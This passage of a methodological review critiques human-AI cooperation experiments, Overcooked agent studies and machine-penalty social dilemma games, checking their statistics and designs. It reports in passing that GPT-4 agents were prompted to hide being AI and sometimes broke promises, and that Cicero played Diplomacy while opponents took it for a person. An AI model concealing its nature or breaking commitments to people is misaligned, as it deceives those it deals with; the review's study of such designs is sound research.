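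In the 2019 study, the human-model agent also beat the agent trained in a population, but in the 2021 study the two did not differ significantly. Strouse and colleagues point out that the earlier population had only three agents and theirs had 32, and suggest that three may have been too few to produce varied partners. If so, the human-model agent won in 2019 partly because its competitor was weak.

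### A study whose numbers add up

The 2021 study is still the best model for comparing scores. Every participant played four one-minute games with each of the five agents, using a different layout for each of the four games. Participants first practised alone, and the researchers randomised the order of layouts and agents. Participants earned 10 cents for every dish, so they had a reason to keep working with an agent they disliked.

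The analysis included a term for each person, and its degrees of freedom match the design. If 114 participants each played four games with each of four agents, there would be 1,824 games. Subtracting one for the overall average, three for differences between agents and 113 for differences between people leaves 1,707, the number in the paper. The comparison of two agents, which covers 912 games, also matches, since 912 − 1 − 1 − 113 = 797. All 114 people therefore contributed every game. This doesn't rule out bias from dropout, because the 114 may include only people who finished.

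In the statistical model, one agent's lead over another was the same for every participant, which can make the standard error too small. But the winning agent, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), led the human-model agent by 7.8 standard errors, so the result would be clear even if the true standard error were twice as large.

The evidence on preferences is weaker. Participants preferred FCP to each of the four other agents, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.047. All four differences remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the human-model agent is only just significant, and it would not be under the stricter Bonferroni correction.

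### Weak and borrowed competitors

A new agent can rank first because researchers trained its competitors badly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* introduced CoMeDi, an agent trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. On the Coordination Ring layout, people delivered an average of 3.68 dishes with CoMeDi and 2.24 with a competitor called ADAP. But when each agent played with a copy of itself, ADAP delivered only 1.90 dishes, compared with 5.36 for CoMeDi. The paper reports trouble training ADAP's partners, some of which scored nothing. CoMeDi did outperform this ADAP agent, but we can infer little from that about how a well-trained one would have done.

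*PECAN* went further and reused human results from an earlier paper for four of its five competitors, arguing that the procedure was the same. Its own 15 participants played with the new agent and with the fifth competitor, MEP, which trains with a deliberately varied population. The same procedure doesn't guarantee similar participants, and one group might have had more gaming experience. With the standard deviation of 40 points assumed in the previous section, the averages of two separate groups of 15 would differ by 15 points or more about a third of the time, even if both played with the same agent. The reused scores could therefore put the agents in the wrong order, though the comparison with MEP used new data.

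Comparisons with human partners have similar problems. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, one expert player averaged 3.25 dishes on Coordination Ring with eight people. These eight played in person and were separate from the 25 Prolific participants. They met the expert only after playing with all the agents. The paper concludes that CoMeDi surpasses human-level performance (p = 0.045).

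The eight people's extra practice should have helped the expert, which makes CoMeDi's lead more impressive. But these eight may have been less skilled than the people from Prolific, which would make the lead less impressive. A single expert also can't represent human players in general. The p-value was so close to 0.05 that a different expert or eight other partners could easily have changed the conclusion. The ranking of the agents is better supported, because the same 25 people played with all of them and the researchers used a paired test.

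Carroll and colleagues compared their agents with earlier recordings of human pairs. Before training their models of human play, they discarded recordings in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. If they also used this filtered set for the comparison, the human average left out the weakest pairs, which would make it harder for an agent to beat. Another bias, which the researchers expect to be small, lowers the human average. The pairs played games of about 1,200 time steps, but the researchers took the score after 400, so the pairs had no reason to rush a last soup before that point.

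### Whether the best scorer is the best partner

None of the eight descriptions includes each agent's score with a partner who stands still. Without this figure, readers can't tell how much of a winning score comes from coordination. The 2021 study comes closest, because it also paired its agents with untrained agents that move more or less at random.

FCP trains with self-play agents saved at three stages, from untrained to expert. The researchers also tested a version that trained only with the experts. The table shows the average number of dishes each version delivered in longer games with a simulated human and with an untrained partner.

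| Version of FCP | With a simulated human | With an untrained partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with all three stages | 10.6 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Trained with experts only | 4.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The full version scored far higher than the weaker version with both a nearly useless partner and a simulated human. But replacing the nearly useless partner with the simulated human added only two dishes for the full version, compared with 3.7 for the weaker one. If coordination is measured by this gain, the weaker version ranks higher.

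This calculation is limited because an untrained partner may block the agent, which a motionless one in a harmless spot would not, and because the simulated human's solo score is missing. Still, it suggests that FCP owes much of its success to getting work done whatever its partner does. That ability is useful, and people liked FCP, but it is different from responding well to a partner.

A participant in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* wrote that CoMeDi "could work by himself, literally, and get the same 100 score" on Cramped Room. The paper measured how many dishes people delivered alone, which few studies do. Pairing CoMeDi with a cook that does nothing would have tested the participant's guess without recruiting more people.

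Some researchers measured how agents moved and which cooking pots they used. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP moved 35% of the time, more than the other agents, and took this as a sign of fewer collisions. FCP also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did. In *PECAN*, the new agent took 57% of its soups from one pot and 43% from the other, while MEP took 89% from one. Using both pots helps when a person might fill either. Movement is harder to interpret because an agent that does most of the work also moves a lot.

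The evaluation of COLE shows how researchers can misread what makes a good partner. On Coordination Ring, people scored slightly higher with MEP than with COLE and also rated MEP higher. Li and colleagues found that MEP always went round the ring counterclockwise, so people could easily fit in with it. They call the good ratings a misconception, because MEP's strategy was fixed and COLE's was more varied. But the participants may have judged correctly that MEP was easier to work with, since knowing which way a partner will go is a large part of coordinating on a narrow ring.

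### What the CooT scores can support

In the *CooT* study, 36 people played eight games with each of four agents on Coordination Ring. The average scores were 63.5 ± 9.5 for CooT, 53.0 ± 5.1 for MEP, 51.0 ± 3.8 for BC, and 40.5 ± 5.2 for HSP. BC imitates the recorded moves of other agents, and HSP trains with partners that have hidden preferences. *CooT* reports that its agent won by a clear margin, but the section on the human study gives no significance test, and the table's caption doesn't define the figures after the ± sign.

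The definition matters a great deal. Ignoring the fact that the same people played with every agent, the 10.5-point lead over MEP has three possible readings:

| If the ± figures are | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviations across three training runs | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviations across 36 people | 1.8 | 5.8 |

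The paper's other tables use the second definition. The lead could be due to chance under the first two readings, but it is clearly real under the third. A paired test on each person's averages would settle whether the lead is real, and the researchers already have the data to run one.

The evidence on preferences is easier to judge. Each of the 36 participants picked one best agent, so the choices are independent. Eighteen picked CooT, eight picked MEP, and five picked each of the other two. If people chose at random among the four agents, 18 or more would pick CooT in only about one in a thousand experiments.

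Participants also wrote a comment about each agent. The researchers asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find comments that mentioned adaptation or were negative, and a researcher checked the results. Nine comments described CooT as adapting, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. *CooT* concludes that people found its agent more adaptive and smoother to work with. The counts fit the first claim but fit the second less well, because CooT received 13 negative comments and MEP only 11. The coding was also not blind, because the instructions told the language model which algorithms it was comparing, although hiding the names would have taken almost no effort.

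The study is still a good argument for testing with people. With artificial partners on the same layout, HSP had the highest average score (41.1), followed closely by MEP (40.3) and CooT (38.3), with BC far behind (26.2). With people, CooT came first and HSP last. The top three scores with artificial partners were too close to rank reliably, but those results gave no reason to expect that people would score lower with HSP than with BC. The researchers also deserve credit for choosing a layout on which their own agent had shown no advantage.

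### More training runs and shorter games

Two recent studies improve on the earlier ones by testing several training runs of each method. For every game, Chaudhary and colleagues drew the agent at random from five runs, and Zhang and colleagues drew it from eight. *Diverse Conventions* generated only one agent per method for each layout.

In the previous section's example, training runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a study compares two methods using one agent from each, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 14 points. Using agents from eight runs of each method lowers the standard error to 5. Of the changes in the recent studies, this one does the most to justify claims about training methods, because an unusually good or bad run can easily reverse a ranking based on one agent per method.

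The same two studies gave each participant only one game with each agent. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a game lasted 200 time steps. Games of that length in the *CooT* study produced about three soups with the best agent, so a pair that delivers a soup just too late can lose a quarter of its score. Such accidents make the ranking less certain, but they don't favour any agent and they average out over many participants.

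A more serious limit is how briefly each person plays with each agent. One game is enough to measure zero-shot coordination, which is these researchers' aim, but the agents' ranking could change with longer play. In a design with one game per agent, an agent that adapts between games, like the one in *CooT*, would have no earlier games with that person to learn from. People adapt too. Carroll and colleagues noticed participants learning to keep out of the self-play agent's way, and think this helped self-play agents more than the agent trained with a human model. In the *CooT* study, one participant found that the agent blocked them less over time, while another found that it became confusing after several rounds.

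One short game also gives participants little basis for judging an agent. Zhang and colleagues asked participants after each game whether the agent had adapted to them, but in 200 time steps a person may see only one or two situations where the agent could have adapted.

Zhang and colleagues report 73 participants, of whom 43.1% were male, 55.6% were female and 1.4% did not say. These percentages correspond to 31, 40 and 1 out of 72. The median age of 28.5 also implies an even number of people if the researchers recorded ages in whole years. One person's details are probably missing, which is harmless here, but the same arithmetic can reveal larger gaps in the data.

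### Pay, exclusions and the order of layouts

The targets in the COLE study create a different problem from the caps discussed earlier. Participants could earn a layout's bonus by reaching its target, which was 160 points on one layout, with either of their two agents. Anyone who reached the target with the first agent could earn no further bonus on that layout with the second.

Suppose 60% of people who start with COLE reach the target in that game, only 30% of those who start with its competitor do, and people who have already earned the bonus score 20 points less in their second game. Half the participants play in each order, so the competitor's average falls by 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 points and COLE's by 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3, which increases COLE's lead by 3 points. This effect exaggerates the better agent's lead but can't create one between equal agents.

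Li and colleagues also excluded 18 of their 148 participants, some for incomplete answers and others for giving zero points on every question. Excluding people for all-zero answers is risky, because they might have given zeros out of dislike for the agents. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for the competitor) to 1 (strong preference for COLE), the average among the roughly 33 people who compared COLE with MEP was 0.68. If a quarter of the excluded people had been in this group and all strongly preferred MEP, the average would fall to about 0.60, still in COLE's favour. It would drop below 0.5 only if most of the excluded people had been in this group.

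The paper interprets average ratings above 0.8 as a belief that COLE will outperform its competitor with a probability of over 80%. But an average rating is not a probability, and the same average could come from many people with a strong preference and a few with none, or from nearly everyone having a moderate preference.

All the COLE participants played the five layouts in the same order, which weakens the claim that COLE is especially good on layouts that need cooperation. Two of the three layouts behind that claim, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, came last, when people had the most practice. Order can't explain the whole pattern, since COLE did well on the second layout and slightly worse than MEP on the third. But the paper's own descriptions of the layouts show that only Forced Coordination strictly requires cooperation. The fixed order doesn't affect the comparison of agents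 on any one layout, because each person played with both agents there in random order.

*Diverse Conventions* warns participants that consistently failing to score can lead to rejection. This may discourage beginners from signing up, in which case the ranking applies mainly to fairly confident players. Beginners who do sign up risk losing their pay because of a bad partner.

The papers report ethical safeguards better than they report statistics. Five of the eight descriptions mention ethical review, and Strouse and colleagues also give the committee's reference number. *PECAN* reproduces the full statement that participants agreed to, as do Li and colleagues.

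### Ranking algorithms under equal conditions

Researchers who build agents can reply that they want to rank algorithms, not measure how people behave. If every agent meets the same people under the same conditions, low participant pay or a narrow sample should affect all agents alike and leave their ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues argue similarly that each participant brings the same skill to both agents on a layout, and they avoid comparing scores between layouts.

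This is a good answer to several complaints, because a study that only ranks agents doesn't need human pairs, a sample representative of the whole population or a carefully chosen, fixed order of layouts. It is a less complete answer to the complaint about flat pay, because people may work harder for an agent they enjoy. It doesn't justify borrowed scores or a separate group for the human expert, because the conditions weren't equal in those cases.

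Testing agents under equal conditions also doesn't guarantee that their ranking would hold under other conditions. The agent that leads after one short game with students may not lead after ten games, or with people who have never played. This isn't a flaw if researchers limit their claims to the conditions they tested, but their conclusions often go further. *CooT* concludes from 36 people on one layout that its agent "successfully generalizes to real-world collaborators". Only seven of the 36 had played the original Overcooked game, and 27 were men. The researchers can't defend a claim about real-world collaborators by saying that they only meant to rank algorithms.

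Many of the missing analyses wouldn't require new participants. *CooT* and COLE recorded every move, which is enough to calculate paired differences, compare first games with later ones and count how often the partners passed each other onions.

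## How published social dilemma experiments with machines measure up

People may cooperate less with a machine because they are reluctant to cooperate with machines, because the machine plays badly, or because nobody loses money when they defect against it. Many published experiments can't separate these explanations. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) correctly describes this machine penalty as a recurrent finding, but a finding can also recur because researchers keep making the same design choice, such as not telling participants who gets the machine's money.

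### Bots that passed as people

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues paired people with a learning algorithm in repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos report that mutual cooperation roughly doubled, to about the level between two people, when the algorithm could send ready-made messages. But Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, point out that such algorithms succeeded only while people thought they were playing with a person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the algorithm's skill than of how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

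Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) tested how knowing that an opponent is a bot affects cooperation. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, after being told truthfully or falsely which it was. Using all four combinations let the researchers separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of the information, but they had to lie to two of the four groups. Participants cooperated more with bots they believed were people than with actual people. This advantage disappeared when participants were told they were playing a bot, and playing more rounds with a cooperative bot did not restore it.

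### Exploiting a cooperative AI

Karpus and colleagues told participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or an AI. Their nine experiments had 1,975 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom played one game once. The American figures in the earlier comparison with Japan come from this study. The table adds three games. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Stag Hunt, a player earns most by cooperating if the partner does too. In Reciprocity, the partner has already taken a risk for the player, who then chooses between $1 for each of them and $2 for herself.

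| Decision | Cost of cooperating with a cooperator | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | $0.60 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | $0.60 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | $0.60 | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, last move | $1.00 | 43% | 22% |
| Trust game, first player | None | 74% | 78% |
| Stag Hunt | None | 86% | 80% |

In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people cooperated clearly less with the AI than with a person only in games where cooperating with a cooperator cost them money. Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person (70% and 67% in Chicken, for example), so distrust doesn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that people are keen to exploit a benevolent AI.

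The same pattern would appear if participants assumed that nobody received the AI's earnings, since they would then cooperate only where doing so increased their own earnings. In the main experiments, the instructions said only that the participant's own points would be converted to money.

Two follow-up experiments addressed this by telling participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, which is evidence against a purely financial explanation. But an unnamed institution is a weak substitute for a person who gets paid. The follow-ups also had no new human partners, so Karpus and colleagues had to compare the results with data from before the pandemic, and they think the pandemic made people more cooperative.

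The evidence also varies in strength across games. The trust game result is very strong, but the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken results are significant only in one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. Their two-tailed p-values are 0.055 and 0.051.

Participants read a generous description of the AI as "software that makes its own choices", when it only cooperated at random, at the same rate as earlier human players. In two other follow-ups, the researchers left out a sentence about the AI being sensitive to outcomes. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, so that sentence can't fully explain the exploitation.

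### Calling people machines

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) put 1,988 people in groups of four for a public good game and told some of them that their three partners were "computer programs that make decisions", although every partner was a person. In each of 20 rounds, players received 20 tokens, worth 10 cents, and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. The instructions mentioned a maximum of 40 rounds, so that players wouldn't expect the game to end after 20.

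The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they believed that all their partners were machines.

| After each round, players could | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
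| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Makovi and colleagues conclude that only the combination of rewards and punishments eliminates the penalty. The intervals support a difference between the combination and rewards alone, but the difference between the combination and punishments alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.08). Having both rewards and punishments, rather than just one of them, raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in groups with supposed machines and lowered them by 1.0 in groups with acknowledged humans. Both changes helped close the gap, though the second was not significant.

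The researchers also recruited for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment. Differences between the people available on those days could have affected the results.

### Whether the lie was necessary

Makovi and colleagues defend the deception as the only way to isolate the penalty. If people cooperate less with a real machine, its odd behaviour could be the reason, especially in a repeated game, where one bad move can disrupt cooperation. If all the partners are people and only the label differs, lower cooperation must come from the label. They add that recordings from all-human groups could not replace the deception, because people behave differently when they think they are playing with machines. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including embarrassment when participants learn the truth and the risk that people who expect deception will doubt the labels.

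The first argument is correct about the cause but not about the size of the effect, because mislabelling people doesn't keep their partners' behaviour the same after the first round. All four members of a group believed the others were machines, so all four had a reason to contribute less. Each then saw the others' low contributions. Suppose the label alone lowers each person's contribution by *d* tokens, and each person also gives half a token less for every token the others' average falls. If everyone's contribution falls by *x*, then *x* = *d* + 0.5*x*, so *x* = 2*d*. A penalty of 3.2 tokens, the middle of the first interval, could therefore come from a direct effect of 1.6 tokens.

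A program that copies human play comes closer. Blonski and colleagues truthfully told participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that they faced such a program. For each supergame, it picked one earlier participant and copied what that person had done after the same sequence of moves. Makovi and colleagues could have built similar partners from the play in their all-human groups. Such partners would suit a test of the label even though people behave differently with supposed machines, because the test needs partners who behave as people do with people.

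The truthful version has drawbacks. The program would seem partly human to participants, and it would have few punishments to copy because players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. But a truthful design could probably have shown whether a penalty exists without punishment. It could not reproduce a group of people who all mistake each other for machines, but that situation is rare outside a laboratory.

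The deception had another consequence. Participants who withheld tokens from "machines" were taking money from real people, who earned less as a result.

### Language models with personalities

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in China. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round, after exchanging two messages each way. The partner was a person or a GPT-4 agent whose prompt made it cooperative, selfish or fair, where "fair" meant giving weight to both players' interests but somewhat more to its own. Half the students knew whether their partners were human, and the other half read that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans".

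Among students who knew their partner was a machine, cooperation with the fair agent did not differ significantly from cooperation between people (p = 0.3). Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agent and a full standard deviation lower with the selfish agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that human-like imperfection overcomes the machine penalty, because the fair agent sometimes broke its promises and the cooperative agent never did.

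The other half of the students had not been told that their partner was a machine, but the cooperative agent still got less cooperation from them than people did. Some of them may have guessed what it was, but its poor result may come largely from how it played, because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. The fair agent reached agreements with participants more often than people did with each other, but its skill at negotiating could have offset a penalty for being a machine. To separate the effects of skill and penalty, the researchers would have needed a group that believed the fair agent was human.

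Wang and colleagues also find that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. But this result combines data from three agents that also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated. Testing whether broken promises increase cooperation would require one agent that breaks them at several preset rates.

The comparison with human pairs is less precise than it looks. Each condition had 144 students, but the 16 sessions covered eight conditions, so each had only two sessions. In the human condition, students in a session played with each other, so their results were not independent. Even if they had been, the data would be consistent with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people and the fair agent.

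Cooperating also required little sacrifice. A player who cooperated with a cooperator gave up 10 points so that the partner got 70 instead of 10. Someone who values each of the partner's points at 0.17 of their own would do this, whereas the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used requires a value of 0.43.

The study was stricter about disclosure than most, but it was not entirely open. Students in the less informed half read that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans" even when all of them were one kind. The agents' prompts also included an instruction not to reveal that they were AI assistants.

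### One program with three names

Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) kept the program the same and changed its label. Thirty people played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, described as a person, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and about 48% with each of the other two.

This removes the problem of deliberately different personalities, but the result is fragile. The two differences have p-values of 0.026 and 0.029, and neither is significant after Holm's correction for the three comparisons between labels. The procedure lists the supposed person first, with no mention of varying the order. If everyone did play in that order, boredom, which the pilot study found in long sessions, could have lowered cooperation with the other two. A researcher also read each choice aloud to the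 participant, which may have encouraged people to behave as they thought the researcher expected.

### One machine among several people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that labelling a bot as AI rather than human did not significantly change how much players contributed in a public good game. Three people and one bot played ten rounds, and after each round players saw only the group's total. An equivalence test ruled out a difference between the labels of more than 5 tokens out of 100.

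Mutzner and colleagues may overstate the precision of their data, because they count each of the about 40 participants per condition as an independent observation, although the three people in a group affected each other. They also chose the 5-token margin after preregistering the study. Some participants (18.6%) doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the main findings.

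The result is consistent with that of Makovi and colleagues. In their study, people who believed that only one or two of their three partners were machines contributed as much as people who believed that all three were human. In both studies, a player's contribution benefited at least one partner presented as human, and nobody could see which partner had contributed what. The penalty may depend on whether any person benefits, or on whether players can single out the machine.

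### How much of the penalty survives

The table compares the designs. A dash means that the description of payments doesn't mention the machine's earnings.

| Study | What participants read about the partner | Recipient of machine's money | Length | Pay for performance | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | The truth | Not stated; an institution in two follow-ups | One game | Up to $2 | Real people, but none in four follow-ups |
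| Blonski and colleagues | The truth | Not stated; kept by researchers | 10 supergames | About £2.20 | Real people |
| Wang and colleagues | The truth, or "intelligent machines or humans" | – | 10 rounds, each with a new partner | 0.06 yuan a point | Real people |
| Makovi and colleagues | People called human or machine | – | 20 rounds | About $3 to $4 | People called human |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI called human, rule-based or language model | – | 50 rounds per label | In proportion to score | AI called human |
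| Mutzner and colleagues | Bot called human or AI | – | 10 rounds | £1 per 1,500 tokens | Bot called human |

None of these descriptions mentions a token player, and adding one removed nearly two-thirds of the gap in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues. If a token player removed the same share of the 13-point gap in Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, about 5 points would remain. Detecting a gap that small with 80% power takes roughly 1,550 people per group, and their study had about 100. The lack of a person who receives the machine's earnings probably explains a large part of the penalty in one-off games, but nobody can say how much in any of these six studies.

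Telling participants that their partner is a machine affects cooperation even when the partner's behaviour is the same or similar. Blonski and colleagues found less cooperation with a program that played like a person, and Makovi and colleagues found less with people labelled as machines. Both results might depend on what participants assumed about the money.

Experience doesn't reliably close the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners. In Blonski and colleagues' study, the gap between human partners and the imitating program grew by an estimated 5.5 percentage points from the first supergame to the tenth, although this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People who learn that a machine is cooperative can also learn that it is easy to exploit. In the longest supergames, another program, designed to maximise its own earnings, always opened with cooperation. People playing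 with it opened with cooperation only 57% of the time, compared with 77% with human partners. They averaged 87 points per round, while the program averaged 56.

Communication looks more promising, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who could chat cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with a person. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, they cooperated as much with the fair agent as with people. Chat alone is not enough, because the cooperative agent also sent messages and still got less cooperation than people did. In both experiments, the AI also negotiated and played differently from people, so the results show that a good AI partner can get as much cooperation as a person, but not that people have stopped caring whether their partner is a machine. Neither study reports results for human pairs without chat, although Wang and colleagues'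 students also played without it, so neither can show how much of a penalty the chat removed.

The age of the data is another limit. Makovi and colleagues finished collecting data on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their participants reacted to the idea of a "computer program", which may have little in common with what people now imagine when they read "AI".

### Cicero's Diplomacy games

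Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered Cicero, a program that combines a language model with a planning algorithm, in 40 games of an online league with 82 human opponents. The opponents were unpaid, but they had chosen to spend hours on a difficult game, so they had enough reason to try. They did not know that one player was an AI.

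Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in a game. Its opponents' average of 12.4% adds no information, because the six of them share the remaining points: (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4. An average player would get 14.3%, so Cicero was clearly strong.

Cicero's Diplomacy score is weak evidence of cooperation. Players need allies to make progress but compete for the same territory, so a player can gain by keeping an agreement or by breaking it at the right moment. Good tactics can also raise a player's score without help from others. In about two dozen later games, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had limited ability to persuade and deceive them, and concluded that it relied on strategy. The league results also can't be used to measure the machine penalty, because players took Cicero for a person. Researchers could measure cooperation by comparing how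 often players supported Cicero's moves with how often they supported each other's. They could test for a penalty by telling players that Cicero is a machine in a random half of the games.
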